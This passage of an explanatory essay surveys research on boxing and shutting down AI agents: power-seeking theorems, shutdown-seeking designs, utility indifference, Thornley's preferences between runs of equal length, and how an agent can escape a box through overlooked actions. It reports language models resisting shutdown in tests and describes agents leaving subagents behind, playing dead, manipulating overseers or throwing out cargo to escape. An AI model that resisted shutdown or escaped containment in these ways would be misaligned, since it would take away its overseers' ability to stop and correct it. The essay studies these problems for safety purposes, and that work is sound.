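Suppose the craft takes one photograph per step and has fuel for ten steps. It could use four steps to build and release a camera buoy that will take 50 photographs after the craft is gone. If the goal is for photographs to exist, this plan scores $6 + 50 = 56$, compared with 10 for working alone until the fuel runs out. If only the craft's own photographs count, the plan scores 6, and the craft doesn't build the buoy.

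Whether the craft builds a successor therefore depends on a small difference in wording. The craft ends itself either way, as its designers intended. But if they built the box to stop anything from pursuing the agent's goal, the buoy defeats the box's purpose.

Gunter and colleagues allow for this in their definition of shutdown, which they model as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave. They point out that designers could count a state as safe only if the agent has shut down without creating any remote subagents, but admit that this may be hard to measure in practice. If the craft left behind a buoy with a camera, that would be easy to recognize, but a set of instructions left where another system will follow them might not be.

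It is also disputed whether an agent must care what becomes of its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a doomed agent could let its goal lapse without being irrational. Premise 1 rules this out for the agents in the boxing argument, because they score plans by their current goal. Such an agent will build the buoy if its current goal favors a future with more photographs.

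Another problem is what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that closely resembles a safe state but that it can leave. They prove that shutdown is otherwise fairly robust for agents close to optimal. Suppose every plan that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best is expected to shut down in fewer than $N$ steps. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every plan that scores within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best and doesn't play dead is expected to shut down in fewer than $N + 1$ steps.

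Without the condition about playing dead, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can break the guarantee. A designer who has shown that shutdown is the agent's best plan must therefore also check for plans that closely resemble shutdown and score about as well.

### How many goals favor shutdown

All of this assumes that the designers know the agent's goal. If they don't, they might ask how many of its possible goals would make shutdown its best plan. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this question using Markov decision processes, in which an agent takes actions to move between states and receives a reward that depends on its state. The paper keeps the environment fixed and examines which behavior is best under different rewards.

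The simplest case needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose the agent can end up in any of $k + 1$ final outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about which one it ends up in. Somebody assigns each outcome a reward by drawing independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and no outcome has an advantage over the others, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward:

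$$\Pr(\text{shutdown is best}) = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Shutdown is best 10% of the time when there are nine other outcomes, 50% of the time when there is one, and always when there are none.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require independent draws. They consider the different ways to shuffle the same rewards among the outcomes. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 5, a soft field at 2 and a stable orbit at 0. These three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and only two give the 5 to shutdown. In the other four, the agent does best by surviving. The same is true of any three different numbers, so most shuffles favor survival regardless of the original rewards. If shutdown has only one alternative, half the shuffles favor survival and half favor shutdown.

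Pac-Man illustrates the result. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of lasting situations by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favor not going left, even though most of them are very different from the game's usual score.

A box that removes some of the agent's options makes shutdown more likely to be the best one. Cutting the alternatives to shutdown from 99 to 9 raises that probability only from 1% to 10%. Cutting them to one raises it to 50%, and removing the last one raises it to 100%. If the designers believe they have blocked all 99 ways to survive but have overlooked one, the probability on this measure is therefore 50% rather than 100%.

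Even when $k = 0$, the agent can prefer some ways of ending to others. If it has five ways to end, including immediate shutdown, with a reward drawn for each as before, immediate shutdown is best only 20% of the time.

Even when an agent could keep more options open by surviving, the action that keeps the most open is not always its best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with more options, where the agent can obtain 3/4 on average, and another leads to a state where it can obtain 2/3. Yet the first action is best for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the agent can get what it wants more directly by taking the second action.

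### Whether the counts predict anything

These figures come from counting possible goals, and they predict what an agent will do only if its goal is something like a random draw. Gallow, a philosopher who has studied what random desires would lead a rational agent to do, wrote in an online discussion that the place to challenge his own analysis was its way of spreading probabilities over desires. The craft with ten steps of fuel shows how much that choice can matter. There are at least three reasonable ways to pick a goal for it at random:

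- If somebody draws one reward per step, equally likely to be positive or negative, and applies it to every step, stopping at once is best 50% of the time.
- If somebody draws a separate reward of this kind for each of the ten steps, stopping at once is best about 18% of the time.
- If somebody draws a separate score for each of the eleven possible stopping times, it is best about 9% of the time.

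Gallow describes two opposing effects of random desires. An action that leads to more choices later appears in more of the agent's possible plans, which favors it, but its results are harder to predict, which counts against it. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in a particular case. Both usually apply to staying on, since it leaves the agent more choices than shutting down and has less predictable results.

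In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad criticizes how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either people could solve resistance to shutdown by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states were all much the same and value them accordingly, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

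The same objection applies to using the count to argue for a fatal box. Suppose the craft could crash at any of 1,000 sites or land safely in one soft field. If each site counts as a separate outcome, a crash is best for 99.9% of reward functions. But an agent whose only goal is to keep its clock ticking will choose the field no matter how many crash sites there are.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that we learn little about an agent with one particular goal by shuffling its goals. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. It shuts down, even though most shuffles of its values would have led it to survive. It didn't necessarily get those values by luck, either. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. The bad options outnumber the good one, but that doesn't make him likely to choose a bad one, because his values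 didn't come from a shuffle.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this. Their theorems cover only optimal behavior in finite environments. They note that AI designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That seems right, but it makes the result depend on how designers and training go wrong, which the theorems don't model.

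Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring training into the argument in 2023. As Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume that an agent could have learned any reward function that leads to the best behavior in the situations it met during training, and that all of these functions are equally likely. They put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or go to a state it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favors shutdown, swapping the rewards of those two states produces one that doesn't, provided the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. Adding more states that it can keep returning to makes shutdown less and less likely to be best.

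Thorstad rejects the assumption that all of these reward functions are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never encountered one in training, since it can apply what it learned about theft to new cases. This is a strong objection to the assumption, but it doesn't show that a system will learn the right lesson about shutdown. Thorstad accepts that training might include too little experience of shutdown requests.

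The most careful reply to the skeptics is by Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney compares what an agent can bring about if it survives with what it can bring about if it doesn't. A dead agent can do nothing more, so only one probability distribution over outcomes remains open to it. A living agent could usually produce the same distribution by doing nothing, and it may be able to produce others. Surviving then can't make its best option worse, and it may make it better. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose an option that strictly adds to what it can bring about. If the option expands the possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. (By the same reasoning, an agent may accept some risk for the sake of more options, which is part of the appeal of a long-shot escape.)

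This supports the claim that a doomed agent will often delay its end, since even a few more steps may let it affect something. It also shows when that reason disappears. If the box is so tight that nothing the agent does in its last ten steps makes any difference, living and dying offer the same possibilities, and Tarsney's random agent is in effect equally likely to choose either. And if the agent is penalized just for running, as the craft is at −1 per step, it can't get the same results by sitting still as it would by being dead. Tarsney admits that the comparison needs some idealization.

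He also concedes that his results may have limited predictive use. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so ranking them by how much power they give requires knowing more about the agent's goals. The results become more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is nearly the opposite of being in a tight box.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if a goal requires an agent to run for some length of time, shutting it down sooner makes the goal less likely to be achieved. This holds for any such goal, so the argument doesn't need to count goals or assume that desires are random. But Clark grants that knowing the direction of this effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". He also says that the value to an agent of making people less likely to override it is an incentive if the agent has a worthwhile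 way to do so, and only a regret if it has none. The same distinction applies to a boxed agent's interest in surviving. In a dead-end state, the value it would place on living longer than the box allows is only a regret, because it can't affect which plan the agent chooses.

Tests on real systems give some evidence about early shutdown but none about dead-end states. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply with shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%.

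Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. That would hardly reassure an agent concerned with its own survival, so those models were probably trying to finish their assigned task. Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since it still resisted in 67% of runs after Schlatter and colleagues clarified that it should allow the shutdown even if it hadn't finished.

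## Agents that want to be shut down, or do not mind

The language models in those tests had math problems to finish, and shutting down got in the way. Designers could remove that conflict by making shutdown the goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. To get some work out of it first, they would place it in an "unfriendly environment" that prevents it from achieving shutdown until it develops a dangerous capability.

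Developers who worry that an AI will learn to hack could lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code, and promise to open the safe once the AI has done enough work. If the AI can't hack, its quickest way to the button is to do the work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe, presses the button and stops. A robot that shouldn't leave its room could have the button next door, and an AI that shouldn't go online could find the shutdown instructions on a website.

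Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is an easier goal to specify than something like human flourishing. Developers could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and reward the AI in training for getting there. Goldstein and Robinson also expect less of what they call entrenchment. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to keep making and counting them, using more and more resources. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking, and a running AI can't wrongly believe that it has already shut down, at least if shutting down means ceasing to exist.

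### Conitzer's safety valve

Conitzer adds a second goal to this idea. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and if it can't, it should do some useful job instead. He compares this to a safety valve on a boiler, except that the valve opens when the AI's intelligence, rather than the pressure, gets too high.

His AI sits inside two sandboxes (isolated computing environments), one within the other, and communicates with people through a narrow interface such as text messages. The off switch is between the two sandboxes. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. They deliberately make the inner one weak, so that any capability approaching a dangerous level lets the AI quickly escape it and reach the switch. If they worry about manipulation, for example, they could add puzzles about what other people are thinking and have the inner sandbox open when the AI solves them. The puzzles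 would have to be easier than manipulating someone.

An AI may have good reason to avoid setting off an ordinary tripwire, which monitors for dangerous behavior, but Conitzer's AI wants to set it off.

He also tries to say what it would take to prove that the valve works. He describes an AI by a list of its capability levels, which he writes as a vector. For every dangerous vector $\vec{c}$, there must be a lower one, $\vec{a}$, such that:

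- any AI at $\vec{a}$ or above can get out of the inner sandbox;
- developers will at some point try an AI at some level $\vec{b}$ between $\vec{a}$ and $\vec{c}$, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful;
- that AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button;
- the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

If all of this holds, nobody ever creates an AI at $\vec{c}$, because the AI at $\vec{b}$ would have come earlier and ended the project.

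Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at 8 for hacking and 3 for persuasion, and that any AI with at least 5 for hacking and 2 for persuasion can get out of the inner sandbox. If the developers test an AI with 6 for hacking and 2.5 for persuasion, it gets out and presses the button, which warns them. If they go straight from an AI with 4 for hacking and 2 for persuasion to one with 8 and 3, they get no warning. They also get no warning from an AI with 4 for hacking and 9 for persuasion if that much persuasion is dangerous and the only exit requires 5 for hacking.

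Conitzer calls his assumptions "rather strong", and much of his paper is about how they might fail. The last condition depends on what developers do after an AI shuts itself down. They may simply strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and competition may push them to do this repeatedly. Even if they investigate each shutdown carefully, he thinks a dangerous capability that nobody anticipated will probably emerge eventually.

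He also worries about an AI that fails to find the exit for years while people come to depend on it, then finds it one day and stops, so he would prefer puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves. These would also keep it from wasting working hours on attempts to get out.

### Which premises remain

The table compares both designs with the five premises of the plain boxing argument.

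| Plain boxing argument | Goldstein and Robinson | Conitzer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent carries out its top-scoring plan | Needed, and its goal must be shutdown | Needed, and it must put shutdown ahead of its other job |
| 2. The limits fix which plans it has | Needed, but to keep shutdown out of easy reach | Needed, with one weak set of limits and one strong set |
| 3. All its plans, or the best one, end in destruction or shutdown | Only the best one, and only once it can reach the button | The same |
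| 4. The set of plans doesn't grow | Dropped | Dropped, but capabilities must grow in small enough steps |
| 5. The designers' list of actions is complete | Replaced by a list of dangerous capabilities | The same, with an exit for each capability |

Neither design ensures that the agent ends "whatever its goal", but both can still work despite some of the mistakes that would make a plain box fail. If the designers of the doomed craft overlook a way to refuel, a craft that wants to take photographs will refuel and escape, but one that wants to shut down has no use for the fuel unless it would help the craft reach its off switch.

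The designers still have to make shutdown available to the AI before any dangerous capability, and more attractive than any harmful way of bringing shutdown about. To do this, they need to know which capabilities are dangerous, how hard each one is to acquire and what the AI really wants. This is different from knowing everything the AI can do, but it isn't clear that it requires knowing less.

### Getting people to press the button

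An AI that can't reach its shutdown button may be able to make somebody else press it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warned that an agent that valued shutdown highly enough might do deliberate harm so that its programmers would switch it off. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on its normal work if nobody presses the button. If somebody presses it and the agent shuts down, the agent receives a fixed value, here called $S$.

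Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers have a 10% chance of pressing the button anyway. By misbehaving, the agent can raise that chance to 90%, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 8. Its two scores are

$$\text{behave: } 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1S = 9 + 0.1S$$
$$\text{misbehave: } 0.1 \times 8 + 0.9S = 0.8 + 0.9S$$

Misbehaving scores higher once $S$ is above 10.25. An agent that cares about nothing except shutdown is far past that point.

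Goldstein and Robinson's earlier draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, dismissed this objection fairly quickly. They wrote that if the AI manipulated people into shutting it down, the only result would be that it shut down, and people could start again with another AI. Commenters replied that the AI might do something terrible to get switched off. One compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, the first unless it gets money for a staple factory and the second unless people shut it down. People would respond by trying to shut the AI down, which gives the first AI a reason not to make the threat but gives the second what it wants.

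Goldstein and Robinson give a better answer in the published paper, where they treat manipulation as a sign that somebody has built the environment badly. If an AI that should draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its developers should build the next version so that misbehavior is less rewarding than drawing the animals. They could respond to misbehavior with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it is almost off and cannot speed up the process. Goldstein and Robinson say critics would have to show that no suitable environment is possible.

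This works for disturbing pictures, because people can look at them, switch the AI off and learn from the experience. It is much less reassuring if the first misbehavior is a disaster. Conitzer would say that an AI able to manipulate people should already have found the exit, so it would have no need to manipulate them. That is a sensible aim, but it depends on the developers judging correctly whether finding the exit is easier than manipulating people for a mind that may be quite unlike theirs.

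### Harmful routes and helpers

A shutdown goal does not specify how the agent should reach it. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world. An AI might also delay its shutdown to make sure that nobody can ever switch it back on. One commenter on the draft pointed out that an AI seeking *permanent* shutdown might want to disempower humanity first, so that people could not revive it.

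Goldstein and Robinson reply that disempowering people to prevent a revival would usually be a bad gamble. People might block the attempt, so the AI would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutting down. For example, say that pressing the button leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of revival, and that disempowering everyone first would cut this to 1 in 10,000. If the attempt to disempower people has a 1% chance of failing and leaving the AI running forever, pressing the button is better, but if that chance is below about 0.09%, taking over first is better. The reply therefore gets weaker as the AI becomes more capable, even though people most need it to hold for highly capable AIs.

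Designers can change the AI's calculation by making it care about more than the probability of shutdown. Conitzer wants it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", with little effect on anything else. He suggests making the goal to press the button *and thereby* shut down, so that shutting down by other methods doesn't count. He admits that "gracefully" is hard to specify. Research on AI systems that avoid side effects would help if it succeeded.

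Helpers raise a similar problem. An AI that wants to be shut down might create other AIs to make sure it stays off, or to do the work its developers have asked for in exchange for shutdown. Like the camera buoy that a doomed craft might leave behind, these helpers could keep operating after the original AI is gone. If they don't want to shut down themselves, the original AI's shutdown may leave people worse off.

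Goldstein and Robinson don't think this is a serious problem. They argue that an AI designing a helper faces the same difficulties as a human designing an AI. The helper might learn the wrong goal, so the AI will try to build a safe one, perhaps one that also seeks shutdown. But "safe" here means safe for the original AI's goal, and once that AI has shut down for good, nothing the helper does can affect that goal. As one commenter noted, the AI could keep the helper under control just until the developers accepted the work. The argument succeeds only if a badly designed helper would threaten the original AI's shutdown as well as everyone else.

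### What counts as being off

"Shut down" is fairly clear for a craft with one computer on board, but less clear for software that can run in many places. A commenter on the draft asked what it would mean for AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal, to shut "itself" off. It could stop one calculation, stop the program that requests the calculations, or erase every copy of the model. A retrained copy may or may not count as the same AI.

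One of the paper's authors answered that an AI with humanlike general intelligence would have some idea of what counted as itself, and designers could define shutdown in terms of that idea. For a language model with a running written memory, shutdown could mean that it stopped adding to the memory. The commenter objected that an AI could stop adding to that memory and keep an identical one elsewhere.

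How the AI defines itself could also be dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that believes it is identical with all its copies and anything similar to it. Such an AI might try to destroy the world to make sure that all of itself was off. An AI that defines itself narrowly might shut down one copy and leave a thousand running. Developers have to choose a definition between these extremes and get the AI to adopt it.

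Even a single machine can have unfinished work when it is told to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. If it stops controlling the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. Whether the shutdown has to last also matters. An AI that wants to be shut down only temporarily may set up defenses first, and one that learned in training to shut down as often as possible will want people to keep turning it back on.

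### When the button matters more than being off

Developers can reward an AI for pressing a shutdown button, but the AI may come to value pressing the button for its own sake. Goldstein and Robinson point out that the AI would then have a reason to disconnect the button, so that it could press it without shutting down.

Even a slight confusion of means with ends could lead an AI to delay shutting itself down. Suppose an AI gets 100 points for shutting down and, because of a small mistake in training, 1 point each time it opens the safe that holds the button. If it can open the safe only once in training, it opens the safe, presses the button and scores 101, so the mistake goes unnoticed. After deployment, the AI finds that it can close the safe and open it again. With enough battery for 1,000 openings, its best plan is to open the safe 1,000 times before pressing the button, which scores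 1,100. With an unlimited supply of power, it can always score more by opening the safe once more before pressing the button.

A shutdown goal is unusually vulnerable to this mistake because reaching it ends all further rewards. An AI that is rewarded for approaching its off switch has a reason never to reach it, whereas a paperclip maker that gets a small reward for bending wire will probably still make paperclips.

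Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the wish for shutdown deeper into the learning process by making all rewards negative. That would fix the example of the safe, since opening it would no longer earn anything, but it wouldn't guarantee that the AI learned the intended lesson. A commenter on the draft doubted that an AI would learn this lesson from training with a shutdown button in one simple simulated world. A general-purpose model could easily recognize that world and learn to look for the button only there. Goldstein and Robinson also say that their proposal doesn't help with an AI that behaves well in tests to get released, or with one whose desires change later.

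### Making the agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues dislike restraining an agent that wants to do something harmful. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counter the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has the incentive to do harm. Ideally, it would shut down when somebody pressed its shutdown button, but wouldn't try to cause or prevent the press.

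In the earlier example, the range of $S$ that works can be very narrow. Suppose the agent can also reduce the 10% chance of a press to zero, again by lowering its score by 2. That plan scores 8, which beats behaving if $S$ is below −10, so the agent leaves the button alone for any $S$ between −10 and 10.25. If interfering with the button lowers the score by only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9 and about 10.01. If interfering doesn't lower the score at all, only $S = 10$ works. An agent that gets better at manipulating people presumably loses less by interfering, so the designers have less room for error with a more capable agent.

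Soares and colleagues examine a way to keep the balance exact by adding a correction to the agent's score when somebody presses the button. For each possible first action, the correction makes the agent's expected score the same whether or not the press happens. They prove that such an agent won't accept any loss to change the chance of a press.

One of the method's two serious faults is that the agent won't give up anything to keep itself easy to shut down. If it is writing software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown signal, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose.

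The other fault is that the agent can have a reason to shut itself down. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent evaluates its plans as if the button will not be pressed, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. It therefore expects 10 if it builds the arm, so it builds it and shuts itself down half the time.

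### Why ordinary preferences cause trouble

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows that the difficulty extends beyond agents with this kind of score. The theorem discussed earlier implies that an agent with a preference about its button will tend to interfere with the button, so Thornley asks how often a useful agent could avoid having such a preference.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long run. A run is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and Thornley proves that the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

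The proof depends on the agent's preferences being complete, which means that if it has no preference between two options, any improvement to one makes it prefer that one. If it has no preference between a short run with 2 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a short run with 3 facts to that same long run. For each short run, there can therefore be only one long run where the agent has no preference between the two. In the other 30 or more pairs, the agent has a reason to care when it shuts down.

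People also can't rely on the agent deciding that interfering with shutdown would mean giving up too much. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later. Suppose that, in runs of equal length, it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it doesn't care about an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers a two-step run with 101 facts to a one-step run with 50, so it would give up all 50 facts it could have discovered in the first step to avoid being shut down after it. A more patient agent would give up even more.

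These results show which assumptions a designer has to break, but they don't prove that every useful agent will resist shutdown. Thornley finds no assumption that is clearly both easy to break and helpful to break.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley later chose completeness as the assumption to break. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but has no preference between any long run and any short one, however many facts either contains. By "no preference", he means that the agent would choose between them at random.

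The agent's indifference between long and short runs resembles some ordinary human preferences. Thornley gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. For this person, adding chips makes the mint better, but not better than pistachio. The agent's indifference goes further, because no improvement to a long run, however large, can make the agent prefer it to a short one.

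Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths would not decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Its real choices are almost always between gambles that give different probabilities to the same possible lengths, rather than between a run that is certainly short and one that is certainly long. He also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as someone who doesn't care which flavor a spinning wheel gives them won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias it.

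In his main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or put some effort into resisting it. The run lasts either one step or two. If the agent resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in the first step, but the longer run becomes much more likely.

| | Short run | Long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
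| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximizer resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and only 1.2 if it allows shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two short runs with each other, and the two long runs with each other. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. The 90% chance of a long run doesn't count in favor of resisting, because the agent doesn't prefer 2 paperclips in a long run to 1 in a short run.

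Comparing options this way can be foolish for people. If a shady character asks for $10 to "protect" your parked car, you would rather have kept the $10 whether the windshield is intact or smashed when you return. Paying is still the better choice, because it makes a smashed windshield much less likely. But this is true only because you prefer an intact windshield, even at a cost of $10, to a smashed one, and the agent has no such preference for a longer run over a shorter one.

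### Where indifference runs out

Thornley's guarantee covers situations where the agent must give up something it values to resist shutdown. He thinks nearly all situations are like this, since resistance uses up time, energy or computing power. One exception is that the agent will build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button if that happens to be the best site. Having several buttons would make this unlikely to matter.

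Another exception is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful, and so can expect to make 10 paperclips in the long run instead of 2. Resisting is then worse in the short run but better in the long run, so the guarantee no longer applies. Thornley answers that surviving after only a feeble attempt to resist would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer a feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of a long run only from 10% to 10.01%. That makes the exception less alarming, though his answer depends on the agent drawing exactly this conclusion about itself.

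The agent also needs to plan ahead to be useful. Thornley proposes that it add up its scores for each possible run length and ignore how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the second step. Taking the money now gives $1 in both a short run and a long one, for a total of $2. Investing gives $0 in a short run and $3 in a long one, for a total of $3. If the agent gives both lengths the same weight, it invests, even if it is 99% certain to shut down before the investment pays off. It might therefore plan badly in a box where it almost certainly has little time left, although designers could adjust the weights in training.

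Thornley and his colleagues trained simple agents this way, giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. He reports that it worked well with these agents, but they were much simpler than the systems people worry about. The hope that the method will also work on more capable systems is based on how simple the condition is to learn.

A doomed craft with these preferences wouldn't give up a photograph to jam its operators' shutdown signal, even if jamming would almost certainly let it use the rest of its fuel. It wouldn't end itself early either, so someone or something else would still have to stop it. It could also still have a reason to get out of its box, because it is indifferent only to how long it runs. If it could take over a passing satellite's camera and get twice as many photographs in a run of any length, it would prefer to do so.

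## Why a list of permitted actions is never the whole list

A craft's designers may not have given it any action that would take over a passing satellite's camera, but this rules out a takeover only if their list of its actions is complete (premise 5) and stays complete (premise 4).

People use "action" to mean a command, its intended effect, or all of its physical effects. A command is an instruction a program can issue, such as "open the forward hatch". Its intended effect is what the designers wanted it to do, such as let technicians load cargo on the ground. Its physical effects are everything that happens as a result. The hatch motor draws current and warms up, the craft's balance shifts slightly, and anything loose in the hold can now come out.

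Designers can list every command. If a craft accepts ten different commands and has time for a sequence of 14, there are $10^{14}$ possible sequences, and a computer could generate any of them. Designers can also write down the intended effect of each command, since they chose it. But the physical effects depend on everything the craft touches, and nobody has a list of those effects.

Let $C$ be the set of command sequences and $H$ the set of histories in which the agent ends. The designers' model turns a sequence $c$ into a predicted history $m(c)$, and the world turns it into an actual history $w(c)$. The designers can show that

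$$m(c) \in H \text{ for every } c \in C$$

but the boxing argument needs

$$w(c) \in H \text{ for every } c \in C$$

Both lines use the same $C$, so even a perfect list of commands doesn't close the gap between them. The designers also need to know that their model predicts the commands' effects correctly, or at least whether the agent ends.

Errors in the model don't cancel out, because overlooking an effect that would harm the craft doesn't make up for overlooking one that would save it. If the craft survives in even one of the $10^{14}$ sequences, the designers' claim is false.

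### The craft throws out its cargo

The doomed craft from earlier was 1,000 m from a wall and moving toward it at 100 m/s, with an engine that could accelerate it at 4 m/s² and enough fuel to change its speed by 60 m/s. Suppose that half its mass is loose cargo behind the forward hatch. The craft opens the hatch and brakes. The cargo keeps moving at 100 m/s, out through the hatch and toward the wall.

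The engine pushes as hard as before, but on half the mass. If the fuel weighs little, the same tank can change the speed by twice as much.

| | With cargo | Without cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Fuel | 60 m/s | 120 m/s |
| Distance needed to stop | 1,250 m | 625 m |
| Speed change needed to stop | 100 m/s | 100 m/s |
| Result | Hits the wall | Stops 375 m short of it |

The craft doesn't even have to hurry. It could coast for more than three seconds before opening the hatch and still stop in time.

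The proof that the craft would crash was valid, since no craft with a 4 m/s² engine and 60 m/s of fuel can miss that wall from there. But those figures no longer describe this craft once the cargo is gone. The designers had assumed a fixed mass when they calculated both figures, so rechecking the proof would not have revealed the mistake.

Testing the commands one at a time wouldn't have revealed this way to survive either, because the craft has to combine two permitted commands: opening the hatch and braking. If it opens the hatch without braking, the cargo drifts along with it. If it brakes with the hatch shut, it slows at 4 m/s² and crashes.

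The craft could also survive by throwing out much less. Losing a quarter of its mass would give it an acceleration of 5.3 m/s² and enough fuel to change its speed by 80 m/s. It would run out of fuel before it could stop, but it could move about 337 m to the side, past the edge of the wall at 300 m. It could instead vent coolant. Releasing 2% of its mass sideways as gas at 400 m/s would add about 8 m/s to its sideways speed, moving it 90 m over the whole approach. With the 220 m from its engine, it would clear the edge by about 10 m.

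### Agents inside and outside the world

A fixed list of actions makes sense if an agent and its world interact only through defined inputs and outputs. Single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes this, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain what is wrong with this assumption using two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller, so he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pixels. If the controller has 12 buttons, a list of those 12 buttons covers every action he can take in the game.

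Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. She can think about herself and improve herself. She has no well-defined input and output channels, so no one could list all her possible actions.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and their main example is AIXI, the ideal agent in the theorems about death discussed earlier. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI assumes no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. The boxing argument makes a similar assumption when it gives the agent a fixed set of plans $\Pi$ and lets it pick the best one. But a real craft carries its computer on board, where it shares a battery with the heaters, warms nearby parts and may be able to rewrite the engine's control program.

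Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent like Emmy should reason, not how to contain one. Their critique removes the usual reason for thinking that a list of actions is complete, though it doesn't prove that every list leaves out an escape. Alexei's list is complete by definition, but for a physical machine somebody has to show that the list is complete.

Being part of the world also limits Emmy. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it and won't know everything she can do. A boxed agent may have escapes that neither it nor its designers think of, and an escape helps the agent only if it finds it in time.

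An agent that reasons about itself can even reason its way into rejecting a good option. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple logical agent that can take \$5 or \$10 and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. In logic, any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false. So if the agent takes the \$5, the statement "if I take the \$10, I get \$0" is true. Given enough time to search, the agent finds a proof of that statement and therefore takes the \$5, which makes the statement true. A craft that reasoned this way might prove that opening its hatch leads to a crash. Designers couldn't rely on this defect to keep the craft boxed in, though, because a better reasoner wouldn't have it.

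### Blocking escapes one at a time

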